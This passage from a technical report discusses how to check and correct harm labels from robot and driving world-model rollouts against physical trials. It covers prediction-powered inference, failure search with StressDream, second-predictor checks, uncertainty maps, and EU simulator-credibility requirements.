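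A developer can restore the contact label by giving the animal a box and a path. A flood needs more, including the depth of the water and a rule for when a car stalls or floats. For a fire, someone would have to model heat and smoke and decide how much exposure injures a person. Without such rules, the trainer has to label these harms from the generated video.

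## Checking and correcting labels against real outcomes

Only a physical trial can show whether a harm label matches the real outcome. Physical trials are slow, and the harmful ones break things, so a developer may be able to run only a few hundred alongside many thousands of world-model rollouts. These trials can correct the estimate of the overall harm rate, but they are much less useful for correcting individual labels.

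### Correcting a harm rate

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. To apply it to harm, a developer runs some situations twice, once in the world model and once physically. For each pair, f is the rollout's label (1 for harm, 0 for none) and Y is the real outcome. The estimated harm rate is

(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f),

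where the first sum covers N rollouts and the second covers n paired trials. The first term is the world model's own estimate, and the second corrects its average error.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 rollouts show harm. Of 200 paired trials, 8 end in real harm, and the rollouts show harm in 2 of those 8 and in none of the other 192. Y − f is then 1 in six trials and 0 in the other 194, so its mean is 3%. The corrected rate is 1% + 3% = 4%.

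The paired trials contribute a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or 1.2 percentage points, and the rollouts contribute only 0.1, so the combined error is still about 1.2 points. A million more rollouts would barely change it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses this estimator to evaluate robots, describes the same limit, with extra simulation narrowing the interval only until the variation in the real-minus-simulated differences dominates.

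The 200 real trials alone would also give an estimate of 4%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Matching the precision of the combined estimate without rollouts would take about 262 real trials, so the 10,000 rollouts replace roughly 62 real trials.

The standard error is misleading when disagreements are very rare. If all 200 pairs had agreed, the formula would give the correction a standard error of zero, but the labels could still be wrong in about 1.5% of cases.

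A world model with many false alarms can even make the estimate worse. The Wisconsin team's neutral driving model missed 14% of collisions and showed false ones in 8% of ordinary clips. With those rates and a true harm rate of 4%, the standard error from 200 pairs would be 2.0 points, which is worse than ignoring the rollouts. The remedy is to give the rollouts a weight β:

mean of Y over the pairs + β · (mean of f over all rollouts − mean of f over the pairs).

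Setting β to 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the world model. In this case the best value is about 0.3, which brings the error back to 1.2 points.

### Tests on robots and cars

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. Their method, SureSim, combined 60 paired trials with hundreds or thousands of additional simulations. The benefit depended on how well simulated scores tracked real ones:

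| Policy | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the last case, the simulator distinguished easy starting positions from hard ones but could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones.

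The guarantee holds only if the paired trials are a random sample of the situations the rollouts cover. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took most of their extra simulated objects from a separate library, so their result also depends on the two collections being similar. They used a physics simulator and left video world models to future work.

*Sim2Val* (2025) comes closer to a learned world model. It pairs real driving logs with a neural simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, then applies the weighted form of the correction. When estimating the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave the same precision as 807 real samples alone. The correlation between simulated and real distances was above 0.9. Every drive has a closest distance, but a collision flag is 0 on almost every drive, so a developer should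 not expect the same saving for collision rates.

Badithela and colleagues also warn that the weighted method estimates its own variance from the small paired sample. In their tests, its intervals could contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

*WALL-SS* (2026) provides the necessary paired data for a video world model. It tested five versions of a robot policy on six tasks, both physically and inside the generated video, giving 600 pairs of outcomes. The outcomes matched in 527 pairs. Of the 332 real failures, 45 were successes in the video, and the other 28 mismatches were real successes that failed in the video. With an error pattern like this, prediction-powered inference would roughly halve the number of real trials needed to estimate the success rate. The reduction would be smaller for a rare harm, because successes and failures were almost equally common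 in this test.

### Why individual labels stay wrong

In the example with 10,000 rollouts, 100 have a harm label and about 400 should. The correction estimates that total but doesn't show which other rollouts, about 300 of them, should have the label. A harm reporter trained on the original labels would still learn that those situations are safe.

Multiplying the reporter's outputs by four would correct the average. But if the missing harms were all collisions with cyclists, this multiplication would raise the predicted risk mainly for collisions that the world model already shows. The developer could instead correct each type of situation separately, but 200 trials spread over eight types would leave 25 per type. At a harm rate of 4%, each type would have an average of one real harm.

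The developer can also apply the formula to the reporter's training loss. They average the loss on the rollout labels, then add the mean difference between the loss on real labels and the loss on rollout labels over the paired trials. For any fixed reporter, this sum is an unbiased estimate of its loss on real outcomes. But each paired trial counts 50 times as much as a rollout, and only six pairs disagree, so a flexible network could reduce the loss by memorising those six.

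A reporter learns more from real trials that compare two actions from the same starting state. *WALL-SS* collected such pairs to train its video model. After a policy made a mistake, the robot was returned to roughly the state before the error, and a person steered it through a better movement. The objects may not return to exactly the same positions, so the two attempts are only approximately matched. A reporter trained on their real outcomes would still have to learn which movement caused the difference in outcome.

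Because training changes which situations a policy reaches, the developer also needs new paired trials after each round of training.

### Matching success rates and rare harms

Developers of robot world models usually report how closely success rates in the model match those on physical robots. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest matches. Its model gives the policy predicted joint states as well as generated camera views, so the policy can react to the arm's predicted position instead of assuming the arm followed the command.

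They also added simulated failures to the training data. A program replayed successful grasps with the arm shifted slightly to one side, and the simulator's physics determined the result. The program kept an attempt as a missed grasp if the object rose by less than a set height, which was at most 5 cm. These attempts made up 10% of the data used in the final adaptation to each robot.

The team compared three policies on four tasks, which gives 12 pairs of success rates:

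| World model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| ProWorld without simulated failures | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The simulated failures barely changed the correlation, but they reduced how much the generated attempts overstated the success of poor policies, which correlation does not measure. On the fitted line, a policy that never succeeds on the real robot would appear to succeed in 10.5% of generated attempts, compared with 18.4% without the added failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar bias in its baseline world models, which showed failed grasps as completed ones and so overstated success most where true success was low.

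The real success rates in ProWorld's test are imprecise, because 200 physical trials across 12 pairs is about 17 per pair. A success rate of 50% measured with 17 trials has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

Even a precise match in success rates would be weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose one policy spills a drink in 1% of attempts and another in 3%. If a spill counts as failure, the spills make the success rates differ by 2 points. If the robot can spill some and still complete the task, the rates may not differ at all. The success rates generated by *WALL-SS* were off by 6.2 points on average, despite a correlation of 0.93.

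A world model can also get the rate nearly right by making errors in both directions. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed 105 real attempts by seven policies in a world model, whose predicted success rates were off by 4.8 points on average. The reported percentages imply that 9 attempts succeeded in reality and 10 in the world model, but only 3 succeeded in both, so the world model missed 6 real successes and showed 7 false ones. Success was the rare event in this test, and predictions of a rare harm could have the same pattern of errors.

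In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement on success extends to how a policy fails. They ran five policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 attempts for each pairing of policy and task, and repeated the attempts in seven world models. People then marked the type and stage of each failure.

The world model that best tracked the policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator on those rates, but only 0.05 on how often the policies failed at each stage. Repeating the attempts in the simulator gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so chance differences between runs explain little of the gap. In one block-sorting task, 66% of a policy's real attempts failed while it was grasping the small block. In rollouts from DreamDojo, one of the seven models, that figure was 6%, and most failures happened at the later placing stage. A harm label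 based on a dropped block would be wrong in many of those rollouts, even if every attempt was correctly marked as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of similar scenes in which the policy's success rate dropped sharply from one scene to the other. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95%), the world model underestimated the drop. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced real success from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Developers who use these models to search for the conditions under which a robot becomes dangerous could easily miss such a drop.

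### Searching for harm with StressDream

Since random trials seldom find a rare harm, a developer may want to look for it deliberately. StressDream, the method that raised the share of detected robot failures from 54% to 94%, searches for a harmful future inside the world model. Seo and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The video model turns random noise into a video of the planned action.
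2. A vision-language model answers whether a named event, such as "the coffee beans spill", happens in the video. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no).
3. The program changes the starting noise in the direction that raises the score, and the video model generates a new video. It repeats this 10 times for robot videos and 20 times for driving.

For driving, the noise consists of 921,600 numbers, and careless changes to it produce absurd videos. A second score therefore keeps the noise statistically similar to the random noise used to train the model. The researchers tested the method on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed, where they could calculate which plans might really end in failure. Without the second score, the method produced many failures that could not happen.

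StressDream can find only harms that the world model can generate, so it cannot correct survivorship bias. Steering the original Vista model, which had not been trained on collisions, towards a crash worked less well than sampling randomly from a version trained on crashes. The 94% figure comes from 100 attempts that all failed in reality, so it does not measure how often the method would generate a failure for a reliably safe action.

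Seo and colleagues used the results to train a robot policy, giving a demonstration a tenth of the normal weight if the steered video showed it failing. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, so the warnings were useful for choosing between demonstrations. But a failure in a steered video shows only that the world model can generate a harmful outcome, so the developer must not count it as a harm label in the average harm rate.

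A better use is to decide where to run real trials. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 situations would really end in harm, and StressDream flags 1,000 situations that include 300 of them. Testing 100 flagged and 100 unflagged situations at random would reveal about 31 real harms, compared with 8 in 200 trials chosen from the whole set. The harm rate is then

0.1 × (rate among flagged) + 0.9 × (rate among unflagged),

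with a standard error of about 1.0 point instead of 1.4. Without these weights, the estimate would be almost 16%. The 31 harms would also give a reporter many more real examples to learn from.

### Checking one predictor against another

A separately trained model can also flag suspicious rollouts. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, used V-JEPA 2 for this. The network receives the first few frames of a generated clip and predicts a code for the frames that follow. The program then encodes the frames that the generator actually produced and computes

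surprise = 1 − cosine similarity of the two codes.

It slides this test along the video and averages the results. To check whether low surprise goes with correct physics, Yuan and colleagues generated 16 videos from each opening image and kept the least surprising one. On PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with real recordings, this raised the score of the generator MAGI-1 from 29.8 to 36.6. Selecting the video with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL instead raised the score only to 30.2.

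V-JEPA's surprise score, like a plausibility probe, does not measure harm. A real crash may score higher than a safe ending because crashes are rare in ordinary video. Discarding every rollout with a high score could therefore remove correct collision labels.

The value of a second predictor also depends on how independent its errors are from the first one's. If two predictors each miss 14% of collisions and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same collision only about 2% of the time. If they learned from similar videos and miss the same cases, that figure could be as high as 14%. A developer needs data from real collisions to find out how often both miss. Until then, the developer has good reason to run a physical trial when the predictors disagree, but can't justify skipping one just because they agree.

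*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the world model to check its own rollouts. One network predicts frames from actions and, in a second mode, recovers the actions from the frames. If the recovered actions differ too much from the commanded ones, the program stops the rollout. This could detect a common error in the Wisconsin accident tests, where the generated car left its commanded path, but not a pedestrian fading from view while the car drives as commanded.

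Tseng and colleagues treat the difference as an indicator of reliability rather than a probability of error, because the second mode was trained on real frames but is applied to generated ones. A developer should leave a stopped rollout unlabelled, since the harm might have occurred if the rollout had continued.

### Video models that mark where they are unsure

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model to estimate its confidence in each small part of a frame. An added network reads the generator's internal features and outputs q, the probability that a piece of the compressed frame is within a chosen distance of the true one. In one version, the training loss is

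(q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the piece was close enough and 0 if it was not. Suppose that such pieces are right 70% of the time. The expected loss is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7, so the network gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. The result is a heat map over the video. In tests on robot recordings, the uncertain regions matched visible errors, and the method also detected unfamiliar conditions on a real arm.

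A map of where the world model's predictions are uncertain is more useful for harm labels than one uncertainty score for the whole video. The label may still be reliable if the uncertainty is about the wallpaper, but if it is about the gap between a gripper and someone's hand, the developer can withhold the label or run a real trial.

But the confidence is about the compressed image, and a small error in that image can decide whether two objects touch. Good calibration on familiar recordings also does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere, and in Singh's walking simulator the disagreement between prediction heads greatly understated the true error. To check confidence in harm itself, a developer should group rollouts by their predicted probability of harm and compare each group with real outcomes. Among actions given a 10% chance of causing harm, about one in ten should actually cause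 it.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. The assessment covers five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces physical data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using it are competent, and whether it suits the intended test. Manufacturers must compare simulated results with physical tests and account for the remaining uncertainty. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving use the same five properties.

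For a learned world model, a high correlation between success rates would support only part of this case. A manufacturer using generated rollouts as evidence about collisions would need paired results on collisions or close substitutes, such as tests with soft dummies, and would have to report missed harms separately from false alarms. The manufacturer would also need to repeat the comparison after each retraining of the world model, because retraining can change both error rates.
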